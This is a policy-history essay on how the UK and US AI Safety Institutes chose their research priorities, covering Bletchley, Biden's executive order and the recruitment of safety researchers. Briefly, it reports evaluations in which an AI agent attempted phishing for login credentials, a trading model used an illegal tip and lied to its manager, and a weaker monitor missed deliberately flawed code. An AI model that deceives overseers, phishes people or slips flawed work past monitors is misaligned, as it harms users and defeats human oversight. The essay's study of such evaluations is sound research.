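Joe White, Britain's technology envoy, suggested that the country's main motive was to avoid duplicating other forums. If so, Downing Street could have chosen the agenda without believing that misuse and loss of control were the worst risks. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that British officials also pointed to the countries those forums left out. The Bletchley guests outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI included China, Nigeria and Indonesia. An EU official quoted by PoliticsHome called AI "a bit of a crowded space" internationally and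 thought the G7 process might have been enough.

The wording of the scope shows some signs of diplomacy. Officials wrote of combating misuse by "non-state actors", which avoided an argument about state hacking at a meeting that included China. CSIS contrasts this with Washington, where many people who work on AI and cybersecurity see China as a major concern. The founding paper refers to "malicious actors", a phrase that can include states. When officials wrote for a British institution, they dropped the limit to non-state actors but kept the two categories. This suggests that the categories mattered to them for more than diplomatic reasons, although the papers came so close together that some of the overlap could be convenience.

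Britain also had a domestic reason to set up a testing institute. Mian told MPs that the country had regulators for data protection, medicines and competition, but still had to build the ability to assess the most capable models before their release. That reason would have outlasted the summit, unlike the wish to avoid duplicating the G7.

But a gap doesn't explain why officials chose loss of control in particular. Clifford told MPs about another unanswered question, which was whether so few companies in so few countries should control such powerful technology, and where that left poorer countries. Officials could have made that a third category. For loss of control to go on the agenda instead, someone had to think it deserved ministers' time, and Clifford evidently did. His *What does the future of AI look like?*, written after the summit, called misuse and loss of control the two areas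 of "biggest potential risk" for the global community.

### Influence between the Taskforce and the summit

The Taskforce had been hiring for about three months when the scope paper came out. The Taskforce's first progress report, with examples from cybersecurity and biology, had appeared eighteen days earlier. The government had announced a safety summit before Hogarth's appointment, so his recruits can't explain the summit's focus on safety, but they were in place early enough to influence the scope paper's choice of categories.

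Taskforce staff certainly influenced the discussion at Bletchley. They had a place in the opening plenary, and the summit's risk roundtables began with presentations of their early results. Mian told MPs that this work had "animated" the discussions, including one on whether AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. Clifford had promoted the Taskforce to politicians before the summit. In The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, he praised it as a peer of the leading companies and hoped that Bletchley would speed up the building of similar public bodies abroad. On this view, the summit was partly a way to spread the Taskforce's existing work.

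The summit also put pressure on the Taskforce. Mian described it as an "important test" and a milestone, because the government wanted early findings ready to present. Researchers with a fixed date and a known list of topics have a strong reason to work on what they can show at the event. The demonstration of class bias may be an example, since the programme included a roundtable on such harms, but the staff may equally have been working on bias already.

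The summit's clearest contribution was access to models. In June three companies had promised to let the Taskforce examine their models. At Bletchley nine developers agreed to work with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea on testing their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that this testing was for "the most extreme risks". Anyone can check a released chatbot for bias, but testing whether a new model helps with bioweapons before its release requires the company's cooperation. An institute with this kind of access would tend to focus on catastrophic risk whoever worked there. The agreement was voluntary, though, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

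## The case for the Biden executive order as the cause

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which was binding on federal agencies. The American institute did not yet have any staff. The order defined dangerous AI and set agencies tasks with deadlines, whereas Sunak had mostly set out his wishes in speeches and announcements. On this version of the leadership explanation, the institute worked on weapons and cyberattacks because the president had already ordered that work.

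### The breadth of the order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens by listing the harms that careless use of AI could cause: fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and, last, risks to national security. Its eight principles are that AI should be safe and secure and that the government should promote competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, guard privacy, manage its own use of AI and lead other countries. Biden gave agencies tasks as varied as speeding up visas for researchers, advising patent examiners on AI-assisted inventions and improving healthcare for veterans.

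Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico, which called the 111-page order a "laundry list" and suspected the White House of using its size to hide growing tension between rival AI factions in Washington. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, gave a more favorable explanation in Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, comparing AI policy to a decathlon in which the government cannot choose its events.

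The order did lean towards safety and security. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) point out in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that the order's section on safety and security is its longest, with eight parts. Even so, an official who wanted the new institute to study discrimination could have found plenty of support in the text.

### The definition, clause by clause

Most of the order's demands on AI companies, and several of NIST's tasks, depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". The early clauses of its definition require a model to be trained on broad data, which excludes programs built for one job, such as reading X-rays. The model "generally" uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its data rather than from examples that people have labelled. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training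 adjusts, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Taken literally, these clauses exclude a small model that specialises in biology, however dangerous it is. A separate rule partly covered such models by requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

The rest of the definition requires that the model perform very well, or could "easily" be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents is still a dual-use foundation model if it has the underlying knowledge. Testing a model against this definition therefore means finding out what it can do once its refusals are removed.

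Biden's drafters gave three examples of the danger. A model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could also enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

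The weapons example is about amateurs, since a state that already has a weapons programme is not short of experts. The cyber example requires automation and many possible targets, so a program that helps a hacker exploit one known flaw would probably fall short. The third example is the most ambiguous, because the drafters did not specify whether the evading is done by the AI system itself or by a criminal who uses AI to hide from the authorities. The reporting rule makes it more likely that they meant the AI system. Until NIST wrote its guidance, companies had to tell the government about any tests they had run for "self-replication or propagation", which are things a system does itself.

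The definition introduces its examples with "such as", so other dangers could count. But bias would be hard to include, since few people would call it a serious risk to national public health or safety. The definition thus set a priority that the eight principles had not. Its examples also match the two categories, misuse and loss of control, that British officials had chosen five weeks earlier for the Bletchley summit. Officials in the two capitals may have read each other's drafts or listened to the same experts.

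### NIST's tasks and the institute's first outputs

Biden's order assigned the work to the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The Associated Press article *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as created by the order. More precisely, the Commerce Department set it up at Biden's direction to help carry out the department's tasks. NIST's main tasks were due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

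Five days after the deadline, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went through the results in a public interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). WilmerHale's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, covers the same releases.

| Task | Closest output |
|---|---|
| Adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI | Final version, 26 July 2024 |
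| Adapt NIST's secure software framework to generative AI and dual-use models | Final version, 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use models | Draft on misuse, 26 July 2024; second draft, January 2025 |
| Start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as cyber and biology | Work in progress; the misuse draft covers part of it |
| Help provide testing environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Software for testing how AI systems respond to attacks, July 2024 |

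NIST also had 180 days to start working with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers could spot customers who ask for dangerous sequences. Kelly told CSIS that the administration had not missed any of the order's deadlines. This slightly overstated her own institute's record, since the order required NIST to "establish" guidelines for dual-use models and the institute published a draft for comment. Still, the institute's outputs closely match the tasks in the order, which is the best evidence that the order set its priorities.

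The institute's strategic vision, published on 21 May 2024, is less helpful because an institute devoted to fair lending could have adopted the same one. Its goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce summarised its principles as saying that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

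The misuse guidance shows much more of the order's influence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) quotes the order's definition of these models in full and cites the paragraph that called for the guidelines. It advises developers to list how malicious people might use a planned model, estimate its abilities before building it, and decide how much risk they would not accept. It then advises them to protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once the risk is under control. The dangers it names include weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The concern about such images also comes from the order, which had asked for ways to stop AI from producing them.

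But the institute's staff chose to exclude bias, discrimination and hallucination (false claims that a model presents as fact) from the guidelines, and referred developers to other guidance. The order had left that choice open. Its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, explicitly includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so the guidelines could have covered discrimination.

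The staff also moved away from loss of control. The first draft lists the order's third danger, as the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", among the ways people misuse models. A system that escapes oversight by itself is not being deliberately misused, so the guidance doesn't cover it. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drops deception from the list and excludes accidental harms in a footnote. Its new appendices cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. If the recruits had been using the order to pursue their own worries about runaway AI, they would probably have included those worries in their main publication, though they may have planned to deal with them elsewhere, for example in tests.

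### The testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST presented the agreements as building on the executive order and on the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White House.

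The institute's testing of models is less closely linked to the order than its guidelines are. The order's first principle called for reliable evaluations of AI systems, but NIST's own tasks were to write guidance and help provide places to test. For unreleased models, the order required companies to report the results of their own tests, under a rule run by a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. So the institute went beyond its assigned tasks when it arranged to test the models itself. Britain had been doing similar work for a year and had won promises of access to companies' models at Bletchley, and its example may have influenced the institute as much as the order did.

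Kelly also told CSIS that the institute would not limit itself to models above the 10^26 threshold, because smaller, more efficient models were doing surprisingly well on scientific tests. She wanted to follow new capabilities wherever they appeared. This was a sensible departure from the order, and someone at the institute had to know the models well to see the need for it.

### The tasks added in October 2024

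The order had also called for a National Security Memorandum on AI, a presidential directive to the defence, intelligence and other agencies. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024. In it the White House (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Within 180 days the institute had to seek to test at least two frontier models before release, and to look for four abilities in particular:

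- helping with offensive cyber operations
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

Further guidance for developers was due by the same date. The institute also had to report its findings to the president within 270 days, and every year after that.

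This is the clearest catastrophic-risk mandate that either institute received. The last two of the four abilities that had to be tested bring back the concern with loss of control that the misuse guidance had left out. Tests could also cover civil rights, privacy and bias, but only "as appropriate".

The memorandum is weaker evidence of cause than the order, though, because it came so late. The institute had a technical staff by then, and officials who draft an agency's instructions normally ask the agency what it can do. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, noted that the memorandum's instruction to test two models followed the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Biden was in part ordering the institute to do what it had already arranged. The staff alone can't explain the institute's work on autonomy, however, because the White House had asked companies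 about self-replication in 2023. The memorandum's 180-day deadline passed on 22 April 2025. By then Biden had been out of office for three months and President Trump had revoked the original order.

### What Biden, Reed and Raimondo believed

Biden took a personal interest in AI, but his known worries don't match the definition very well. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners. The last, in the Oval Office, was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media, and he told his staff that it could not move at a "normal government pace" this time.

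Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that Biden was alarmed after seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog and hearing software copy a voice from three seconds of recording. He worried that scammers might call older people using a relative's voice. These fears explain why he made labelling AI-generated content a priority. The only hint of a runaway system in Reed's account is a film Biden watched at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about" if he hadn't been concerned already. That anecdote does not explain the order's clause about automated vulnerability discovery.

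Reed had more influence on the text. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits him with leading the work that produced the companies' voluntary commitments and the order. His earlier concerns about technology were mostly privacy and children. Politico's *Bruce Reed, summoner of the techlash* (2021) describes a contentious meeting on both subjects at Facebook in 2018, and he had advised Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media.

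By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had people worried about plagiarism and jobs, but Reed had started to think that the public was not worried enough. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of him, he invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris' colleagues to the White House. Reed was therefore alarmed well before the order, but his alarm was about technology in general. Somebody with more specialised knowledge had to turn it into a definition that mentioned non-experts making weapons.

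Raimondo, whose department housed the institute, usually described safety as a way to increase innovation. She said that "safety fosters innovation" when she announced the strategic vision, and Kelly told CSIS that Raimondo had held this view all along. Raimondo also wanted rules, as the title of NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024) indicates.

By November 2024 Raimondo's language had become starker. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*, prepared for the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, she warned that AI could replace the human mind and discussed workers' fears for their jobs. She added that some experts even worried about extinction, though like Sunak she attributed this fear to others. The speech is poor evidence of what she thought when the White House was writing the order, more than a year earlier,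 but it does suggest that she would not have obstructed catastrophic-risk work.

For all three leaders, what they ordered is better evidence than what they believed. Sunak's speeches were consistent with his Taskforce's new job. Biden worried mostly about fakes and scams, but the executive order he signed singled out weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. So if the order set the US institute's priorities, Biden influenced them more by using his authority to sign it than through his own worries about AI.

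### Kelly's part in the order

Raimondo named Kelly as director on 7 February 2024. The Commerce Department described Kelly's role in drafting the order as "integral", and an official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning. Reed called her a driving force behind the order, and Kelly described herself the same way to CSIS.

The biography in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* more specifically credits Elizabeth Kelly with the order's "domestic components", where she led work on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. She was a lawyer with a master's degree in social policy who had helped to build a startup and then advised Biden on economic policy. Nothing in this record connects her with the order's passages on weapons or loss of control.

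Kelly's background makes it harder to explain the institute's focus by her personal interests. If she had steered it towards the subjects she knew best, it would have studied lending, hiring and privacy. Instead, she announced when she took the job that her first priority would be the tasks that the order had assigned to NIST. This fits the leadership explanation, which predicts that officials will carry out their mandate whatever their own specialism. A sceptic could answer that a director with no technical training has to rely on the researchers she hires, which would have given them more room to choose what the institute studied.

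### Why the institute was narrower than the order

Kelly explained the institute's focus on frontier models with what she called its "origin story". She divided the executive order into three parts. One promoted innovation. Another dealt with the use of AI in particular decisions, such as loans and jobs, which she left to existing regulators, much as Emran Mian had done in his evidence to British MPs. The third concerned the underlying models and was the institute's responsibility.

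The text largely supports her. Biden encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers on competition. He asked the Patent Office for advice on inventions and the Council of Economic Advisers for a report on the labour market. Even NIST kept some of the broader work, since the misuse guidance refers developers concerned about bias to the generative AI profile that NIST published the same day. Because other bodies were covering these subjects, the institute could ignore job losses without anyone in the White House thinking it had neglected its duty.

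But the division of labour can't be the whole reason, because the White House assigned work on weapons to other offices as well. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Energy Department had to build tools that test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity. If the institute had taken only the subjects that no other office had been given, it would have had little reason to work on biology. It did so because the order specifically mentioned cybersecurity and biosecurity in its instructions to NIST, and because the institute's staff then chose misuse as the subject of their first guidance, which the order allowed but did not require.

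NIST's earlier work suggests that the order made a difference. Before October 2023, its best-known contribution to the field was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to the risks that AI poses to individuals, organisations and society. Elham Tabassi, who led that work, became the institute's chief technology officer. Without the order, NIST would probably have kept writing broad guidance like this, and it had no obvious reason to start with weapons.

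The dates also suggest that the order, rather than the recruits, was the cause. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and 100 days later Raimondo announced the institute's first two leaders, Kelly from the White House and Tabassi from NIST. Paul Christiano, the best-known researcher to join from outside, was not named that day but was head of safety by the end of July 2024. The order's definition and its instructions on cyber and biology were therefore more than three months old when the institute's outside researchers began to arrive, so none of them can have written those passages as its employee. People with similar views could still have influenced the drafters in other ways. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a White House adviser had hired staff with ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor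 in Anthropic.

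## The case for the recruits as the cause

Biden's order gave NIST a definition of dangerous AI and a list of deadlines. The British Taskforce had nothing so detailed when Ian Hogarth became its chair in June 2023. In announcing his appointment, the UK government said the Taskforce would "look at the risks surrounding AI" and do safety research, but it did not list the risks. Parliament didn't list them either, because ministers later created the institute without legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. According to the recruitment explanation, the staff filled this gap with the subjects they already worried about.

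To test for "the risks surrounding AI", a researcher first has to pick a specific danger, such as help with hacking, and decide what a model would have to do before anyone should worry. Then somebody has to write the tasks, find experts to score the answers and arrange access to the model. A team of a few dozen can do this for only a handful of dangers, so choosing one means leaving others untested. A minister would see few of these choices and would be unable to judge some of those.

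### Discretion as a reward

Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, here a minister, gives a task to an agent, here an official or researcher, who knows more about the task and may have different aims. Gailmard and Patty (2007) model one version mathematically in *Slackers and Zealots*. Their principal is a legislature that needs expert officials. Expertise takes effort to acquire and is worth little outside the job. Officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who don't. The legislature can reward officials with discretion, the freedom to settle policy questions themselves. Only zealots value that freedom, so only they find it worthwhile to become experts and stay. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a government can sustain expertise "only at a cost of its politicization", meaning that its experts have policy aims of their own.

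The Taskforce offered much the same bargain. Hogarth acknowledged in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, in October 2023, that he could not match the salaries of AI companies: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, reported that Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the institute that month. She told him the move was worth it for the chance to shape how AI systems are governed, which is very close to the reason a zealot in the model would give.

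Officials in the model learn on the job, however, whereas the Taskforce's recruits were already experts and could have earned far more elsewhere. The lower pay probably made the selection stronger, since researchers who mainly wanted money had little reason to apply. Because the recruits arrived as experts, they had also formed their views about AI before any minister could influence them.

### The chair and his call for applicants

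Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, the Financial Times published his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, about systems that could improve themselves without human help. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2023), he wrote that such a system could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might even destroy the human race. He expected it would take a catastrophe to wake governments up. He owned a few shares in Anthropic, but thought it was caught in the same race as its rivals. He wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the European physics laboratory.

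On 18 June, the day of his appointment, Hogarth used Twitter to ask AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. He said the Taskforce had £100 million to spend on AI safety and a global conference to prepare for. He didn't mention public services, which were still among the Taskforce's official aims. The same day, a forum user with no connection to Hogarth copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum (ojorgensen, 2023, *UK Foundation Model Task Force*). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it gives priority to risks to humanity's survival. The user told readers that Hogarth seemed to take such risks from AI seriously.

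Applicants had to say which technical projects the government most needed to carry out in the next few months to advance AI safety, and what they wanted to do to move those projects forward. Hogarth had just started and had hardly any researchers, so it's more likely that he wanted the answers themselves than that he was only testing how candidates think. If so, applicants were already helping to set the agenda.

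One forum post can't show how many recruits came from the movement. Hogarth's form also invited people who had done technical research on the effects of AI models on society. Still, word of mouth clearly mattered. After a trip to California that autumn, he thanked AI researchers there for "telling their network to join". Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes a Taskforce job advertisement that asked for candidates who cared about the "societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". That wording would have appealed to people worried about humanity's distant future, but a specialist in online discrimination could also have applied.

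Hogarth measured success by his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which also affected whom he hired. The department had three years when he arrived, 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. Someone who had spent 20 years on discrimination cases would have added nothing to the total. An engineer who had worked on chatbots at Google would have counted, whatever they thought about catastrophe, so the measure favoured the AI industry as well as the safety community.

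### The first recruits and advisers

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023, some of its early staff had worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which all study how to keep advanced AI from causing disaster. The report does not give the number from each. Yarin Gal, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, became research director. David Krueger, who led a Cambridge group working partly on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), joined to help while the Taskforce "scopes its research programme". So at least one researcher from the safety community directly helped decide what the Taskforce would study.

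Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presents the critics' case. It reports that Krueger had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, and had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders. The article is hostile throughout and treats ties to Google DeepMind as equally suspicious. It shows that some of these people belonged to a community with strong views about AI, but doesn't connect any particular project with those views.

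A research paper is better evidence of a link between the recruits and the Taskforce's priorities. In May 2023, before Hogarth's appointment, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and manipulation, and for any tendency to use them to do harm. Four of the 21 authors soon worked with the Taskforce. Leung joined its staff, Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined its board, and Divya Siddarth came on secondment from a partner organisation. The Taskforce then built a testing programme much like the one they had proposed. The paper was public, though, and an official with no link to its authors could have copied the idea.

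The advisory board was less one-sided than its critics suggested. Only two of its first seven members, Bengio and Christiano, were AI researchers. Three were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's summit representative, was vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor. Security officials worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons as part of their jobs, so their presence is another possible explanation for the Taskforce's interest in those dangers, even if nobody feared runaway AI.

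By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four of them worked mainly on extreme risks from AI: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. Others, such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, brought ordinary technical skills.

### Tests that no minister had named

The clearest sign of the recruits' influence is the Taskforce's interest in autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help. When the Taskforce announced its partnership with ARC Evals on 7 September, it noted that the organisation had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for this ability. Ministers had not mentioned autonomous replication in the UK government's April announcement or when they appointed Hogarth. The government's summit scope paper of 25 September and Sunak's speech on 26 October do not mention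 it either, and refer to loss of control only in general terms.

The table compares the Taskforce's early lines of work with those texts.

| Line of work | How the Taskforce took it up | Government texts before November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying by AI systems | Partnership with ARC Evals, 7 September | Loss of control in general, no mention of copying |
| Deception by AI systems | Partnership with Apollo Research, 30 October | Loss of control in general, no mention of deception |
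| Supervising a more capable AI system | Redwood Research demonstration at Bletchley | No mention |
| Cyberattacks | Partnership with Trail of Bits, 7 September | In the scope paper and Sunak's speech |
| Biological threats | An example in the progress report, 7 September | In the summit objectives, 4 September |
| Social harms | Partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, 7 September | Outside the summit's scope, but promised in Sunak's speech |

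Ministers had asked for work on loss of control without saying what to measure, and organisations from the safety community supplied the measurements. The UK government's founding paper for the institute included both self-copying and deception that November, so on these two subjects ministers wrote the staff's existing agenda into the mandate.

The demonstrations at Bletchley show what the partners contributed. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the demonstrations three months later. ARC Evals, by then called METR, showed an AI agent trying to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent planned the scam and researched its target, but it failed to set up an email account or build a convincing website. Apollo Research gave a model a simulated job as a stock trader, put it under pressure and had a colleague pass it an illegal tip. The model used the tip 70% of the time and often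 lied when its manager asked about it. Redwood Research had one model write code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model check it, and the weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

The government's own staff worked on more than catastrophic risks. They built the bias demonstration that Clifford described to MPs, for which they invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model to recommend careers. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it did so 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian.

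The institute's February 2024 account of its testing is stronger evidence for the recruitment explanation. The institute said that it had set its first agenda after talking to industry and academia, and that it would work on serious and plausible dangers for which its staff or partners had the necessary skills. So the staff and partners it could recruit helped determine what it studied. Ilott and Leung also wrote in *Our First Year* (2024) that there had been "no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be".

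The institute had also narrowed the founding paper's list of misuse dangers, in which ministers had included persuasion and large-scale disinformation. In February the misuse team had only two subjects, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which the institute chose because they could do large-scale harm. Persuasion had moved to a different heading, as something an autonomous system might do to people.

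The institute's work on societal effects also changed with its staff. In October 2023 the Taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, to help evaluate social harms. By February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that she would collaborate in other ways, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Krueger had gone back to academia. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, took over the societal work, and the institute said it would pay particular attention to effects on people's psychology and beliefs. The founding paper had also listed privacy, discrimination and trust in institutions. Summerfield's background seems to have influenced the agenda in a field that has little to do with catastrophe, which suggests that recruits' influence doesn't depend on effective altruism.

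Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director at the same time as Summerfield, had led a team at Google DeepMind working on the alignment of very capable AI. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published test results. They covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts, one of the institute's four official subjects. The reason may have been practical, since studies of how chatbots affect people need human volunteers, and in February the institute was still setting up ethical oversight for such studies.

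### Christiano and the dispute at NIST

In the United States the argument over recruits centred on Christiano. He had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign because they expected him to get a senior post at the American institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism, and to the related view that humanity's long-term future should come first, would damage the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process.

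VentureBeat based its report on "at least two" anonymous sources. It said they had direct knowledge of the situation, but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. The report is good evidence that somebody close to NIST was angry, but only weak evidence that the staff were in general revolt.

VentureBeat also reported, without identifying its source, that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Christiano herself. She named him head of AI safety on 16 April, along with four other appointments, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Her officials may have picked him, so the announcement doesn't prove that the choice was hers. If it was, a political leader overrode the agency's existing staff to bring in a man well known for his worries about AI. The anger would then support both explanations,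 because Raimondo would have made the decision and the scientists who objected must have thought that the person in the job would affect the institute's work.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had assigned to NIST. He also welcomed a quick appointment, because the order's deadlines were tight. But he understood the scientists' unease about setting up an evaluation programme for "hypothetical risks", since NIST's reputation rested on careful measurement.

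Christiano does not seem to have changed the American institute's direction. Its misuse guidance left out loss of control, the problem he was best known for. The American recruits had less to decide than the British ones, who started earlier and with a vaguer brief.

### What the leaders knew

Sunak could hardly have been surprised by Hogarth's views, which had appeared two months earlier in a Financial Times essay with a headline about God-like AI. The government's announcement praised Hogarth's commercial experience and did not mention the essay. But officials had examined his interests closely enough to make him agree to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe. If Sunak chose Hogarth because of Hogarth's fears about AI, some of the influence attributed to Hogarth was Sunak's.

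In Gailmard and Patty's model of discretion, the legislature deliberately gives experts freedom because it gains more from experts with their own aims than from officials who know little. A prime minister who wanted quick results from scarce experts could have given recruits freedom for the same reason.

Hogarth's recruits did not get everything they might have wanted. Their chair had called for significant regulation and a Cern-like body to replace the commercial race, but Sunak's government introduced neither. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote in the institute's fourth progress report that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation, and he described the institute as part of a strategy "driven by the Prime Minister" and Donelan. A government appointee would be unlikely to contradict ministers in an official report, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. Sunak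 gave the recruits wide freedom to decide what to test but no power over the companies whose models they tested.

Knowing a chair's general outlook also does not amount to approving each project. Sunak may never have heard of autonomous replication, even if he wanted a chair who took extreme risks seriously. In that case, his choice of Hogarth would explain why the Taskforce studied loss of control at all, but its work on autonomous replication would be due to the recruits and their partners.

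### Skills and convictions

The government had few people to choose from. It noted in the founding paper that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced AI systems, mostly inside the companies that built them. A minister who wanted independent tests within months had to go to groups like ARC Evals, whatever their philosophy.

On loss of control, the recruits' skills are hard to separate from their fears. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the direction of AI safety research as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism, and traces technical problems such as supervising superhuman AI back to worries about existential risk. People had learned to test for self-copying because they feared it. In 2023 the government could not easily have hired an equally skilled team without those fears, so the recruits'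 skills alone can't fully explain this part of the agenda.

Cybersecurity is weaker evidence that the recruits set the priorities. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software, led the work at Trail of Bits. The firm split a cyberattack into stages and compared how well models and experts handled each one. Any competent security company could have taken a similar approach, and GCHQ would have wanted to know the results even if no one in the safety community had applied for a job.

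Some of the other outsiders had quite different concerns. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help govern new technology, sent its founders, Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to design social evaluations. Siddarth also co-wrote the extreme-risks paper with three others, so a person could belong to both camps. Before Bletchley, eight experts reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). They included Bengio and Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. But the reviewers only gave comments, while the recruits stayed on and ran the tests.

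## The case that safety advocates persuaded the leaders first

In both countries, leaders had called for work on extreme risks before most of the recruits arrived. This timing matters much less if, as the persuasion explanation holds, the recruits' community had helped to persuade those leaders.

The spiked opinion piece *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) presents a hostile version of this idea and contains the line "The weirdos have captured Westminster." The "weirdos" are effective altruists, rationalists and members of related movements. According to the piece, they would have stayed obscure without money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. Money can pay for research institutes and open letters, but whether a prime minister took notice depends on who spoke to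 him and when.

### Epistemic communities

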